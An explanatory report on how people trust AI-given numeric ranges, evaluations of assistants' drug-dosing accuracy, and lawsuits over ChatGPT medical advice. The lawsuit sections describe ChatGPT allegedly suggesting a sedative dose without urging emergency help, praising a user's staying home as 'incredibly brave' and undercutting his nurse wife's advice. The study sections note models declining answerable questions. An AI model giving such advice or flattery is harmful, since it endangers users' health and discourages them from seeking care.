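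Readers are also more confident when the AI is more certain. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people made decisions with advice from an AI system and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They averaged about 5.9 when the system's certainty was high and between 5.5 and 5.7 when it was low. The difference was small but unlikely to be due to chance, and explaining the AI's uncertainty had no effect on people's confidence. They were slightly more confident when the advice was correct, so they could partly tell good advice from bad, but the AI's certainty affected their confidence more.

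Wrong advice can be worse than none. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) compared people who could ask an AI for advice on six questions with people who had to answer without it. The advice was wrong, and access to it lowered the share of correct answers by about 18 percentage points. Access also made people much more confident and less willing to admit that they didn't know. Raising the stakes reduced the gain in confidence by about a quarter but had no measurable effect on accuracy. Someone looking up a dose for a sick child has more at stake than the participants did, but these results give little reason to expect that worry alone will help them notice a wrong number.

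Taking advice can also build trust in the adviser. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), people wrote plans with or without an AI's suggestions. A quarter of the plans written after advice were more than 80% similar to the AI's text, compared with 1% of those written without it. People who received advice ended up more confident in the AI, and those who relied on it more also gained more confidence in themselves.

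Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What large language models know and what people think they know*, found that users overestimate how accurate models' answers are. In a later KFF poll, 69% of those who asked AI about health at least monthly were confident that they could tell true information from false. They may be able to spot a claim that contradicts common sense, but a wrong dose range doesn't look odd.

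More cautious wording does not reliably improve decisions. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) reviews earlier experiments, including one in which hedged answers made people less confident and less likely to accept the AI's advice, but no more accurate. They discounted good answers along with bad ones. In another, by Zhang and colleagues, confidence scores did not improve decisions because people struggled with the same cases as the AI. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps only if the reader has a better way to find the right one. The review also suggests that feedback on the AI's actual performance can influence people more than its stated confidence does.

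These experiments tested decisions, answers and written plans, so applying their results to numeric ranges is an extrapolation. Readers probably treat a narrow range like a statement of high confidence, since both imply little doubt. The results don't show how strongly a range's width affects readers, or whether putting "90%" next to the range makes a difference.

### A simple model of harm

The expected harm from a range depends on how often the truth falls outside it, what a miss costs, and how often a check catches the miss in time. Because a miss on one side can cost far more than a miss on the other, the two sides need separate terms:

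expected harm = (chance truth is below × cost below + chance truth is above × cost above) × (1 − *c*)

Here *c* is the chance that a check catches the miss. Suppose an engineer asks how much weight a bracket will have to carry, gets an interval of 80 to 100 kg and buys a bracket that holds 100 kg. If the true load is below 80 kg, the bracket is stronger than necessary and the engineer has wasted $10. If the load is above 100 kg, the bracket may break, at an average cost of $5,000.

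With 90% coverage and misses split evenly, there is a 5% chance of a miss on each side. The expected harm without a check is about $250, nearly all of it from the high side. With 70% coverage, the expected harm triples to about $750. A check that catches four out of five misses reduces these figures to $50 and $150.

The model is crude because it gives every miss the same penalty, although a load of 300 kg is worse than one of 101 kg. It also leaves out the drawbacks of an overly wide range, such as the steel wasted on a bracket built for 1,000 kg.

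An error in one direction usually does more harm than an error in the other because it is harder to undo. A machinist can take more metal off a shaft that is too thick but can't put metal back on one that is too thin. With a hole, the harder error to fix is making it too large. A doctor can often raise a painkiller dose that proves too low, while an overdose may cause harm before anyone notices. With an antibiotic for a severe infection, too low a dose may be the greater danger. An investor who has borrowed to buy stocks may have to sell after a fall and miss the recovery, whereas an unexpectedly good year does no harm.

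The interval score applies the same penalty to misses above and below the range, so a model with a good score could still miss mostly on the more harmful side.

Misses can also be more common on one side of a range than the other. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4o ten years of monthly returns for a stock and asked for an 80% interval for a future return, which should leave 10% of outcomes on each side. Over 500 trials, 19% of the actual returns were above the interval and 11% were below it. Most of those misses would be good news for someone who owns the stock but losses for someone who has bet on a fall. The same interval can therefore be fairly safe for one user and dangerous for another, and an assistant can't tell which applies without knowing the user's position.

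For permitted ranges, the model should instead use the chance that the user picks a value the rule forbids. In the earlier example, a patient with failing kidneys is given the dose range for most adults. Any dose the patient picks from that range is forbidden, so the chance is 100% if the patient follows the answer.

### Why a narrow range discourages checking

Checking a range takes time and is worthwhile only if the result could change the decision. If an engineer choosing a bracket is given a range of 80 to 100 kg, the same bracket suits every value, and checking further seems pointless. If the range is 60 to 200 kg, the engineer has to find out more before buying anything. A reader who takes the ranges at face value therefore sensibly checks the narrow one less.

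But the width is often wrong. Renda and colleagues found that a model's confidence is only weakly related to its accuracy, so narrow ranges can discourage people from checking in the cases that need it. In the bracket example, suppose the narrower range has 70% coverage and also makes the engineer less likely to check, so that checks catch two in five misses instead of four in five. The expected harm is then about $450. That is nine times the $50 for a range with 90% coverage and checks that catch four in five misses, because three times as many ranges miss and three times the share of misses gets through.

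### Ten ranges in one job

A single job often needs several ranges. Designing a small machine, for example, might require ten estimates of loads, temperatures and material strengths. If each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value, and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten do is 0.9^10, or about 35%. If each range has a 70% chance, the chance that all ten contain the true value falls to about 3%.

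| Coverage of each range | Chance that all ten hold | Expected number of misses |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.90 | 0.1 |
| 90% | 0.35 | 1.0 |
| 79.1% (Gemini 3.1 Pro's forecasts) | 0.10 | 2.1 |
| 70% | 0.03 | 3.0 |
| 61.5% (DeepSeek v3.2's forecasts) | 0.01 | 3.9 |

When a design relies on ten 90% intervals, at least one will probably miss the true value, even if all are perfectly calibrated. A designer who wants a 90% chance that all ten hold needs about 99% coverage from each, but in the tests of 99% intervals described earlier, actual coverage averaged 65%.

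At 70% coverage, a check that catches four misses in five raises the chance of finishing without an uncaught miss from 0.03 to 0.54. A check that catches only two in five raises it to 0.14. One miss may not ruin the job, because some errors offset each other, as can happen when the tolerances of several parts add up in an assembly.

Ranges from one assistant in one conversation are unlikely to be independent. If the assistant has assumed the wrong grade of steel, every strength and stiffness based on that assumption may be wrong. When misses cluster like this, the chance that all ten ranges hold is higher than the table shows. With 90% coverage, it could be anywhere from 0.35 to 0.9. But when a job does go wrong, it goes wrong in several places at once. Asking the same assistant for a second opinion is also a weaker check, because it may repeat the wrong assumption.

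## Drug dosing: what the evaluations found

Answers about doses are easier to test than forecasts, because a label, a guideline or a panel of specialists has usually already set the right range. The better models do dose arithmetic well and match pharmacists on some exam questions. They do much worse when the dose depends on a patient's kidney function, other medicines or earlier doses, and they often answer even when the question leaves out information they need.

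### What a dose range depends on

A drug's therapeutic window is the range of blood concentrations high enough to have a useful effect but low enough not to do harm. A rough dose is adequate when the window is wide, but when it is narrow, a modest error can mean failed treatment or poisoning.

The dose that keeps a patient inside the therapeutic window depends on how widely the drug spreads through the body and how fast the body removes it. A heavier person often needs more. Newborns and old people tend to clear drugs slowly. A drug that leaves through the kidneys builds up when they fail, so the same dose may go from safe to toxic within days. The route matters because only part of a swallowed drug may reach the blood, whereas all of a drug injected into a vein does. The formulation also matters because one slow-release tablet may hold a whole day's supply.

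Confusing units also causes dosing errors. Doctors often prescribe a syrup in milligrams, and parents measure it in millilitres. If the syrup contains 20 mg in every 5 ml, a 60 mg dose is 15 ml. A parent who pours 60 ml gives four times the dose.

An assistant's answer can therefore go wrong in several ways. Suppose specialists would give a patient with poor kidney function 10 to 20 mg of a drug a day.

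| Error | The assistant's answer | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong value | 70 to 80 mg | No source gives this range for any patient |
| Wrong unit | 10 to 20 ml | The numbers are right and the unit isn't |
| Missing patient factor | 20 to 40 mg | This is the range for people with healthy kidneys |
| False narrowness | 14 to 15 mg | Specialists disagree across the whole span from 10 to 20 mg, and the answer hides it |
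| Inconsistency | 10 to 20 mg today, 50 to 60 mg tomorrow | The question was the same both times |

One answer can contain several of these errors.

### Wrong values

Intensive-care patients with failing kidneys are among the hardest people to dose. In *User Beware*, Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues (2026) tested six assistants on three invented cases of this kind. The patients were a 25-year-old woman who had stopped producing urine; an 11-year-old boy on continuous dialysis, in which a machine filters the blood around the clock; and a two-year-old girl on unusually intensive dialysis who still produced some urine. For each patient, the researchers asked for an antibiotic regimen, using cefepime for the first two and meropenem for the girl, that would always keep enough of the drug in the blood to stop a particular bacterium.

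Six investigators put all three cases to every assistant between July and September 2025, mostly using the free versions. The team included kidney specialists, pharmacologists and pharmacists, and before the test it agreed on its own answers from the published literature. It also compared the assistants' answers with Lexicomp, a drug reference that many hospitals use. An answer counted as full agreement if the dose, interval and infusion time all matched, and as partial agreement if only the daily total did.

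| Assistant | Version | Agreement with the literature | Agreement with Lexicomp | Average variation in daily dose on repeating the question | Answers that acknowledged uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | Not disclosed | 94.3% | 72.3% | 50% | 50% |
| Microsoft Copilot | Not disclosed | 69.3% | 69.3% | 126% | 6% |
| Claude | Sonnet, 3.5 or 4 | 69.3% | 27.7% | 108% | 100% |
| Perplexity | Sonar (Llama 3.3) | 69.3% | 63.7% | 263% | 33% |
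| ChatGPT | GPT-5 | 50.0% | 41.7% | 469% | 0% |
| Google Gemini | 2.5 Flash | 27.9% | 5.7% | 248% | 33% |

The paper gives Claude's version as "3.5 Sonnet 4", which runs together the names of two models.

Too little antibiotic lets the infection continue, and too much cefepime can damage the nervous system. Copilot twice recommended a potentially toxic daily amount of cefepime for a patient who was producing no urine.

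OpenEvidence, an assistant built for clinicians, did far better than the rest and cited real, relevant papers every time. But it never used the equations pharmacologists use to calculate how fast a drug leaves the body. ChatGPT used them most often, in 83% of its answers.

ChatGPT displayed equations, but its agreement with the literature was only 50%, so equations are a poor guide to the quality of a dose. Perplexity's agreement was 69.3% even though every source it cited was real and relevant, so real citations don't guarantee a good dose. The test had only three cases, and the ranking of the assistants could easily change in a larger one.

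*Performance of 3 Conversational Generative Artificial Intelligence Models*, an earlier study published in May 2025, also reported wrong values, in this case for the largest safe dose of local anaesthetics. ChatGPT exceeded the safe maximum in nine of ten cases, and those nine doses averaged about three times the maximum. In one case involving a mixture of anaesthetics, both ChatGPT and Copilot gave nearly seven times the safe amount. Gemini gave figures in only three cases, two of them too high, and otherwise advised consulting a professional.

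### Arithmetic and units

One of Claude's answers about the two-year-old girl in the kidney study contained two errors. The case gave the dialysis flow as 8,000 ml an hour for a standard adult body surface of 1.73 square metres. Claude correctly scaled this to about 1,390 ml an hour for the girl's 0.3 square metres. It then used a published model of how the body handles meropenem to calculate how quickly the drug would leave her blood, and its equations were suitable.

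After that it recommended 320 to 400 mg a day as a continuous infusion, without showing how it got from the equations to the dose. Even the top of this range was only half the lowest dose that the investigators had found in the literature. Claude also converted the range to an hourly rate and gave 13 to 17 mg per kilogram. The girl weighed 10 kg, so the correct conversion is:

320 mg ÷ 10 kg ÷ 24 hours ≈ 1.3 mg per kilogram per hour

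400 mg ÷ 10 kg ÷ 24 hours ≈ 1.7 mg per kilogram per hour

The stated rate was ten times too high. A nurse who set the pump to it would give the girl more than 3,000 mg a day, at least two and a half times the highest dose in the literature. The answer contained both an underdose and an overdose, and which one she received would depend on the line the nurse read. Hambrick and colleagues argue that such apparent rigour may be more dangerous than no answer, because a hurried reader sees correct equations and trusts what follows.

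The models do very well on simpler calculations. In the summer of 2024, Levin, Orkaby and colleagues gave nine calculations to 101 nurses from children's and newborn wards and to three models, as reported in *Can large language models assist with pediatric dosing accuracy?* (2025). A typical question stated the ordered dose and the strength of a syrup and asked for the number of millilitres. GPT-4o and Claude (identified as version 3.0 in some parts of the paper and 3.5 in others) got all nine right. The nurses averaged 93%, and 17% of them got the hardest question wrong. The small open model Llama 3 8B got six of nine.

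This counts in the models' favour, since nurses do such calculations every day and a mistake can harm a child. But nine questions are too few to establish a low error rate. A model that gets one calculation in four wrong would still have about a 7.5% chance of answering all nine correctly.

The questions also supplied every number needed for the calculation. In *Evaluating the Performance of AI Large Language Models*, Abu-Farha, Abuzaid and colleagues (2025) describe a harder test, run in August 2025, that used 60 invented prescriptions for children. Half contained one error each: 12 wrong doses, 8 wrong frequencies and 10 wrong drugs. Finding these errors required knowledge of the appropriate treatment as well as arithmetic. GPT-4o, which had answered all the nurses' calculation questions correctly, judged 76.7% of the prescriptions correctly in English, compared with 81.7% for GPT-5 and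 86.7% for Copilot.

Copilot detected 29 of the 30 errors, which would make it useful as a second check. It also wrongly flagged 7 of the 30 correct prescriptions, and GPT-5 wrongly flagged 8. In a hospital where most prescriptions are correct, false alarms at that rate would greatly outnumber real errors, and staff might start to ignore the warnings.

### Missing patient factors

A dose that is right for most people can be wrong for the person asking. Barbonus, Sultzer and Bertsche (2026), in *AI Chatbot Answers for Drug Dosing Adjustments According to Renal Function*, used the records of 100 patients from a German geriatric hospital, who were discharged on about 11 drugs each. In October 2024 they gave four chatbots each patient's kidney function and drug list and asked whether any dose needed adjusting. They asked in English and German and repeated everything eight days later, which produced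 1,600 answers. The chatbots were ChatGPT (GPT-4o), Copilot, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Scite, a research assistant. The exact version of GPT-4o is uncertain because the paper names one dated November 2024, after the test had ended.

The answers got worse as kidney function fell. The correlations were weak but statistically significant for three of the four chatbots, and strongest for Scite at −0.357. The possible harm from following the advice also rose, but stayed mild on average. Only eight patients had severely reduced kidney function and none had kidney failure, so the study can't show how well the chatbots perform for the patients who most need dose adjustment.

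Its quality score also combines dosing with other criteria. Of the 21 points available, 8 are for correct doses and 8 are for suitable references, so a chatbot with perfect dosing could still lose more than a third of the points. ChatGPT had the highest median score, 76.2% in English, and averaged above 70% on the dosing items. Scores for single answers from the four chatbots ranged from −19.0% to 95.2%. Negative scores were possible because the scorer deducted points for faults such as misused medical terms.

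The question left out the patient's weight, the reason for each drug and whether the kidney problem was new or long-standing, any of which can change the right dose. The chatbots also had little opportunity to ask for these details because they were asked for a short, precise answer.

Models often make errors even when they have the patient's full record. *RxEval* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave 16 models a patient's real hospital record up to a given moment and asked them to choose the right drugs, doses and routes from a list. GPT-5 picked exactly the right set most often, on 48.7% of 1,547 questions, compared with about 1% for random choice. Newer models did clearly better than older ones, with GPT-4o at 21.7%.

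The facts that models missed were often in the patient's record. GPT-5.4 chose a blood thinner for a patient with a documented allergy to a closely related one. It also chose intravenous magnesium, which leaves the body through the kidneys, for a patient whose blood test suggested kidney trouble. When the researchers repeated the allergy list at the end of the prompt, the models corrected 85.4% of the choices that had ignored an allergy, so at least those errors came from a failure to apply drug knowledge rather than a lack of it.

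Models also apply precautions to patients who don't need them. *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning* (2026) tested 28 models on safety rules that apply only to certain patients. The models were better at applying a rule when the patient met its condition than at dropping it when the patient didn't. They often kept a warning even after stating that the reason for it was absent. An assistant could therefore reduce a dose for kidney disease in someone with healthy kidneys, leaving their pain or infection undertreated.

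Models with extra medical training had no consistent advantage in that study, and such training added little in *RxEval*. OpenEvidence's lead in the kidney study may therefore come more from finding the right papers than from medical training.

### Questions with too little information

People often ask whether they can take another dose of a painkiller yet. The label sets a maximum single dose, a minimum gap between doses and a daily maximum, and a dose must meet all three. Kousar, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Can I Take Another Dose?*, collected 230 such questions about acetaminophen (paracetamol) and ibuprofen, most of them from Reddit. By the labels' rules, the right answer was yes for 74 and no for 114. The other 42 lacked a necessary fact, such as the time of the last dose, or needed a clinician's judgement.

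Each of eight models answered every question five times, and its most common answer counted. Five were open models, including Qwen2.5 and Llama 3, and three came from OpenAI (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.6-terra). The models answered between 44.8% and 62.2% of the questions correctly, while always answering no would have scored 49.6%.

For the person asking, the most important difference between the models is how often they approve a dose that the label forbids, and accuracy does not show this. Mistral-7B approved 60.5% of the forbidden doses, GPT-4o-mini 48.2% and GPT-5.6-terra 14.9%. In one case GPT-4o-mini approved a single dose of twice the limit because two such doses would stay within a daily total.

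GPT-5.6-terra's overall accuracy was only 54.8%, mainly because it was too cautious. It recognised 78.6% of the questions that lacked information, the best result of the eight models, but often said that information was missing when it wasn't. Answering "I can't tell" when a dose is forbidden is wrong but does little harm. In this respect GPT-5.6-terra was much safer than GPT-4o-mini, which had almost the same accuracy but recognised only 9.5% of the questions with missing information.

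Extra instructions mostly reduced one kind of error while increasing another. When given a checklist for considering timing, earlier doses and missing facts, all eight models made fewer false approvals. GPT-5.4-mini then approved no forbidden doses, but its accuracy fell from 62.2% to 30.9% because it declined to decide on most questions. Supplying the label's rules raised every model's accuracy, to 67.0% for GPT-5.6-terra. But six of the eight became worse at noticing missing information, perhaps because the rules made questions look answerable.

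Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, tested for the same weakness with 500 general questions from Indian medical entrance exams. They replaced the correct option in each question with "insufficient information". GPT-4o chose this option 38.2% of the time, GPT-4o-mini 36.8% and GPT-5 19.2%. The open models Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B chose it 23.8% and 15.6% of the time.

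GPT-5 looks worse than GPT-4o here, but it gave a wrong answer with at least 80% confidence on only 18.6% of the questions, compared with 42.8% for GPT-4o. The test is also a little unfair, because removing the right option leaves the facts about the patient unchanged. The question still has an answer, which may lead a model to pick the closest option left.

In another part of the study, the researchers kept the options the same and added a warning that clinical details might be incomplete. The models' confidence barely changed, which the researchers considered a failure. But the warning removed no information from the question, so accuracy barely changed either, and there was little reason for confidence to fall. The painkiller questions are better evidence of how models handle missing information, because they did leave out facts.

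### Narrow answers where experts disagree

Specialists often recommend a range of doses for the patients in the kidney study. Claude's answers matched the team's reading of the literature 69.3% of the time and Lexicomp 27.7% of the time, so the two answer keys must often differ, even though both come from reputable sources. Some answers counted as errors may therefore be defensible.

An assistant that gives a single regimen, or a tight range around it, hides this disagreement. A specialist might recognise the answer as one option among several, but a junior doctor might take it for the only one. Across the six assistants, 37% of answers mentioned any uncertainty about the assistant's ability to answer. Claude's always did and ChatGPT's never did. Claude's warnings didn't make its doses better, since Copilot and Perplexity agreed with the literature as often as Claude did but seldom or only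 sometimes mentioned uncertainty.

In 98% of their answers, the assistants recommended measuring the drug's concentration in the patient's blood, which would let doctors correct a poor starting dose.

Coverage doesn't apply to dose ranges like these. A fairer test would be whether the range includes the regimens that reputable sources recommend for that patient, and whether the assistant states where those recommendations differ.

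### Different answers to the same question

In the kidney study, each investigator also put the three cases to one assistant three times, opening a new browser session each time. Across the repeated attempts, the highest daily dose exceeded the lowest by 0 to 1,000%, so it was at most eleven times the lowest. The difference averaged 469% for ChatGPT, whose highest dose was typically between five and six times its lowest, and 108% for Claude, excluding attempts in which it declined to give a dose. Three attempts make three pairs of answers, and on average 2.25 of the pairs were identical for OpenEvidence, 0.5 for ChatGPT and 0.25 for Claude.

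By contrast, Barbonus and colleagues report that answers were highly reproducible. Both findings can be true because the German study compared average quality scores eight days apart, and two sets of answers can have the same average even if individual doses differ. Even so, Gemini's score for correct doses changed by 16.9% between the two dates for English questions about patients on 10 to 14 drugs. The tasks also differed. Published guidance covers most common medicines for older people, but there is little for a toddler on intensive dialysis, and a model's answers can vary more when it has no dominant answer to recall.

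Other tests fall between these two. When Abu-Farha and colleagues repeated their English cases after two weeks, Copilot gave the same verdict ("error" or "no error") on 90.0% of them, GPT-5 on 86.6% and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 70.0%. Such a verdict can vary much less than a dose can.

Asking a model the same question twice can reveal that its answer is unreliable, but a repeated answer is little evidence that it is correct. On the painkiller questions, GPT-5.6-terra was the most consistent of the eight models, with 93.6% of its attempts matching its most common answer, but that answer was wrong almost half the time.

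### Models and pharmacists reviewing prescriptions

Pharmacists check prescriptions for wrong doses, clashing drugs and missed allergies. Yang, Bian and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Level and Beyond*, gave the same 100 questions on this work to 27 hospital pharmacists and a range of models from late 2024 and 2025. On questions with one correct option, the most senior pharmacists averaged 90.2% and Grok 4 scored 94.1%. On short written answers, which are closer to real reviewing, the senior group scored 0.322 out of 1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.431. GPT-4o scored 0.230, below even the junior pharmacists.

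The best models had an impressive lead over the pharmacists, but the test conditions favoured the models. The pharmacists sat a closed-book exam, although at work they can look up doses. The questions came from training textbooks, which some of the models may have seen. A reviewer scoring 0.431, whether a pharmacist or a model, would still miss many errors.

In April 2026, Huang, Sun and Liu tested five models on 100 Chinese prescriptions from a national pharmacists' competition (*Performance of large language models in prescription review*, 2026). The prescriptions contained 270 known problems, including 94 errors of dosage or use. DeepSeek caught 78.7% of those 94, Kimi K2 74.5%, Qwen3.5-Plus 63.8%, Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro 59.6% and ChatGPT 44.7%. The ChatGPT version was GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so its result is weak evidence about OpenAI's best models. The main score ignored false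 alarms, so a model could raise it by listing every possible problem. Across all kinds of problem, the models did worst on prescriptions for cancer patients and children, where they caught about half of the problems.

Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* that most research in this field uses invented cases or multiple-choice questions. They also cite a trial in Nairobi in which clinicians with an AI assistant made 13% fewer treatment errors. This trial is better evidence of practical benefit than any exam score, but wrong doses are only one kind of treatment error, and the assistant supported clinicians rather than replacing them.

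## Reported cases of people acting on doses and test ranges

In nearly all the dosing tests, nobody took the doses the models recommended. Four cases that became public in 2026 are closer to real use. The Guardian, a British newspaper, investigated the liver test ranges in Google's search summaries, and two families and a former pastor sued OpenAI over advice from ChatGPT. In three of the four cases, a wider range would not have made the answer safe. The fourth concerns epilepsy medicine, and too little about it is public to tell whether a wider range would have made that answer safe.

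None of the three lawsuits appears to have reached a ruling, so most of the public information about them comes from the people suing.

### Liver test ranges in Google's search summaries

In January 2026 the Guardian reported problems with several health-related AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that Google shows above its ordinary search results. The Guardian had searched for "what is the normal range for liver blood tests", among other things. According to The Independent, the summary did not account for a patient's nationality, sex, ethnicity or age. Gizmodo quotes the Guardian describing the answer as "masses of numbers, little context".

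The investigation examined what Google displayed, not a case of an injured patient. Experts warned that severely ill people could mistake their results for normal and skip a follow-up appointment.

Google then removed the summaries for that search and for the same question about "liver function tests". Gizmodo repeated both searches two days after the Guardian reported the removal and found only excerpts from ordinary results. But slightly reworded questions could still bring up a summary, according to IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most*. Since people word such questions differently, removing the summaries for two phrasings protects only the people who use those phrasings.

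Thurrott's *Google Turns Off Some AI Overviews Following Reports of “Dangerous” Medical Information* includes Google's reply. The company would not comment on individual removals, but said that it makes broad improvements when summaries miss context and acts under its policies where appropriate. It did not say that the numbers were wrong, and they may well have been right for some group of patients.

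The experts feared that an upper limit too high for an ill person would falsely reassure them. Among the Ethiopian blood donors, for example, men had a higher upper limit for one liver enzyme than women, so a woman with a raised result could look normal by the men's limit, and a man judged by the women's limit could be alarmed for no reason. Using one range for everybody can cause both errors, and widening it would only produce more false reassurance.

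The range printed beside the result on the reader's own laboratory report is usually the better source. But some people with liver disease have results within that range, so a result inside it can't rule out the disease.

### The Nelson family's suit over a sedative

Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student at the University of California, Merced, died of an accidental overdose on May 31, 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a San Francisco court on May 12, 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026).

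On the day he died, Nelson told ChatGPT that he felt sick after taking a herbal drug. ChatGPT suggested a prescription sedative, gave a dose range, and called this one of his "best moves right now", according to complaint excerpts in Engadget's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose*. His parents say ChatGPT suggested the sedative unprompted, though the conversation had already covered both drugs.

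They allege that he followed the advice. He died from a combination of alcohol, the sedative and the herbal drug, which probably suppressed his breathing. They say that as his symptoms got worse, ChatGPT offered more troubleshooting and never told him to get medical help.

Earlier in the same conversation, ChatGPT had warned that mixing sedatives to reach a heavily drugged state is "how people stop breathing", according to PPC Land's (2026) summary of the complaint. It didn't apply that warning when it gave the range. Models failed similarly in the tests on hospital records, choosing drugs that conflicted with a listed allergy.

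A screenshot from April 2024 shows ChatGPT refusing to answer one of Nelson's drug questions. His parents say this changed with the release of GPT-4o the following month. They also argue that the model processed only a limited stretch of the conversation, which no longer included earlier warnings. That could explain why a refusal from the year before had no effect, but it explains less well why ChatGPT gave a warning and a contradictory dose on the same day, unless the conversation was very long.

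The screenshots are good evidence of what ChatGPT wrote, provided they are genuine and complete, but weaker evidence of what caused the death. Neither Engadget nor Bloomberg Law reports how much of the sedative Nelson took, so we don't know whether he stayed within the range. ChatGPT's suggestion also involved only two of the three substances, and a court would presumably want to know whether he had mentioned the alcohol.

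The family's lawyers go further in their press release, Tech Justice Law's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Medical Advice Results in Overdose Death*, and call the recommended dosage itself lethal, although they attribute the death to the combination in their own account of it.

OpenAI called the situation heartbreaking and said the conversations took place on a version of ChatGPT that is no longer available. The company retired GPT-4o in February 2026. It also said that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care and that its current safeguards are designed to identify distress, handle harmful requests safely and direct people to real-world help.

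The width of this range hardly matters. A drug's permitted dose depends on what else the patient has taken, and for someone who has already taken other drugs that can slow breathing, there may be no permitted dose, which a range of two numbers can't express. Even with a wider range, the advice to Nelson would still have been to take some of the sedative, when the safe answer was to take none and get emergency help.

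### A tapering schedule for epilepsy medicine

In October 2026, the parents of a Chinese woman with epilepsy who had died earlier that year sued OpenAI in a California state court. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for lowering, in steps, her dose of the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

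Law360's summary includes the allegation but not OpenAI's reply, her question, the doses in the schedule or how closely she followed it. OpenAI retired GPT-4o early in the year she died, so she may have used a newer model than Nelson did.

A taper can go wrong in more ways than a single dose range. The steps can be too large or too close together, or the patient may need to stay on the medicine. Lowering an anti-seizure medicine too fast can bring seizures back, so a doctor normally sets the pace and monitors the patient.

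If her doctor had already decided to stop the medicine and ChatGPT's schedule was too fast, a slower one might have helped. Hers would then be the closest of the four cases to a range that was too narrow, because the schedule would have allowed too little time. If no doctor had agreed to stop the medicine, no schedule was safe. Her parents said the medicine was keeping her alive, which suggests that no doctor had agreed, but her medical records would be much better evidence.

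### The Florida suit over "8-10 more" episodes

Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI and Altman on July 22, 2026, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026). His complaint, Tech Justice Law's *Scott Winters v. OpenAI, Inc* (2026), reproduces many of his conversations with GPT-4o.

In June 2025 Winters began having severe dizzy spells. He sent ChatGPT his blood pressure readings and asked what was causing the dizziness. It diagnosed dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as blood pressure, and drew up a recovery plan. According to the complaint, ChatGPT told him a couple of weeks before his medical emergency that his condition would not count as serious until he had "8-10 more" episodes.

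Winters spent most of his time in a recliner. When he mentioned that people at his church thought he should go to hospital, ChatGPT praised his choice to recover at home as "incredibly brave". On July 13 he had chest pain and shortness of breath and called an ambulance. Doctors found large blood clots in both lungs. He survived, but for several weeks he needed his family's help to stand, walk and eat.

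It isn't clear what the 8 to 10 episodes were a threshold for. The complaint describes them as the point at which his condition would become serious, and Quartz (2026) as the point at which he would need professional attention. However, the sentence his lawyers quote from ChatGPT says that he was "nowhere near the count or depth" that leaves people bedbound in the long term. If the number belonged to that sentence, it was an estimate interval for when he might become bedbound, and he may have read it as a permitted range within which he didn't need to worry.

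The answer is unsafe on either reading, because nobody had established why he was dizzy and any of the next episodes could have been the dangerous one. "2 to 20 more" would have been just as bad, because the fault was offering any count to someone who needed an examination.

How much harm the number did is harder to establish. Winters had already been largely confined to the recliner for about three weeks when he received it, so it can explain only the last part of his immobility. He was also often too dizzy to move around, so he would have been immobile some of the time whatever ChatGPT wrote. On June 8 a dizzy spell had forced him to break off a church service, and the emergency staff who examined him judged him stable, so the danger was not obvious even in person.

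According to the complaint, the doctors concluded that the clots had developed because he moved so little, and they also thought that his earlier symptoms might have come from a series of smaller clots. If clots caused the dizziness, he already had them when ChatGPT told him to rest, and the main harm would be the delay in finding them. ChatGPT could have contributed either way, since it encouraged him both to keep still and to stay at home. But the "8-10 more" is relevant mostly to the delay.

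Clinicians' notes, which are separate from the chat logs, support the claim that the diagnosis was wrong. One doctor wrote, "I do not believe he has any dysautonomia", and the patient's occupational therapists noted that he had received unreliable or incomplete information from ChatGPT. But the lawyers chose which notes to quote, and OpenAI has not yet had its chance to contest them in court.

OpenAI said that ChatGPT "is not a doctor" and should never replace medical care, and pointed to its terms of service. According to Quartz, it also said that newer models are better at identifying when someone needs a professional. The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT’s ‘dangerous’ medical advice* reports that OpenAI told another outlet that treating chatbots as the sole explanation for people's medical decisions oversimplifies the issue. That is a fair point, since emergency staff had also examined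 the man, but it is less convincing as a defence of the number.

Winters had also asked ChatGPT in February 2025 whether his PSA results were in the range typical of one kind of prostate inflammation. PSA is a protein from the prostate that doctors measure in the blood. ChatGPT answered that such levels were "not typically expected" with that condition, explained why, and offered to help with a treatment plan. His lawyers object that it should have sent him to a doctor. The answer may have been accurate, and it was cautious in one respect, because it told him that his result didn't fit the condition. But such a mismatch is a reason to look for another cause, and a treatment plan from a chatbot skips that step.

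The complaint also describes doses, including a daily schedule for two supplements and advice on combining prescription medicines. His lawyers present these as unlicensed medical advice but attribute the clots to his immobility.

### Long conversations

Most of the dosing tests used fresh conversations, but Winters and Nelson had been using ChatGPT for a year or more. Nelson's use grew from a few dozen messages a month in early 2023 to about 1,400 a month before he died, according to PPC Land, or more than 45 a day.

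Warnings may become rarer over that time. In October 2024 Winters asked about numbness in his thigh, and the answer included a reminder to consult a healthcare provider. His lawyers chart his later use and argue that such reminders became rarer as he relied on ChatGPT more. The lawyers had an incentive to look for that pattern, and his questions also changed from general to personal. But if the lawyers are right, single-question tests make assistants look more cautious than they are with their heaviest users.

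Winters continued to rely on ChatGPT after he was harmed. According to the complaint, he talked to it on July 14, the day after the clots were found, about the rehabilitation programme his doctors recommended. He wrote that his wife, a registered nurse, would make him go. ChatGPT replied that her opinion "may not be safe for your unique situation".

### What the cases cannot show

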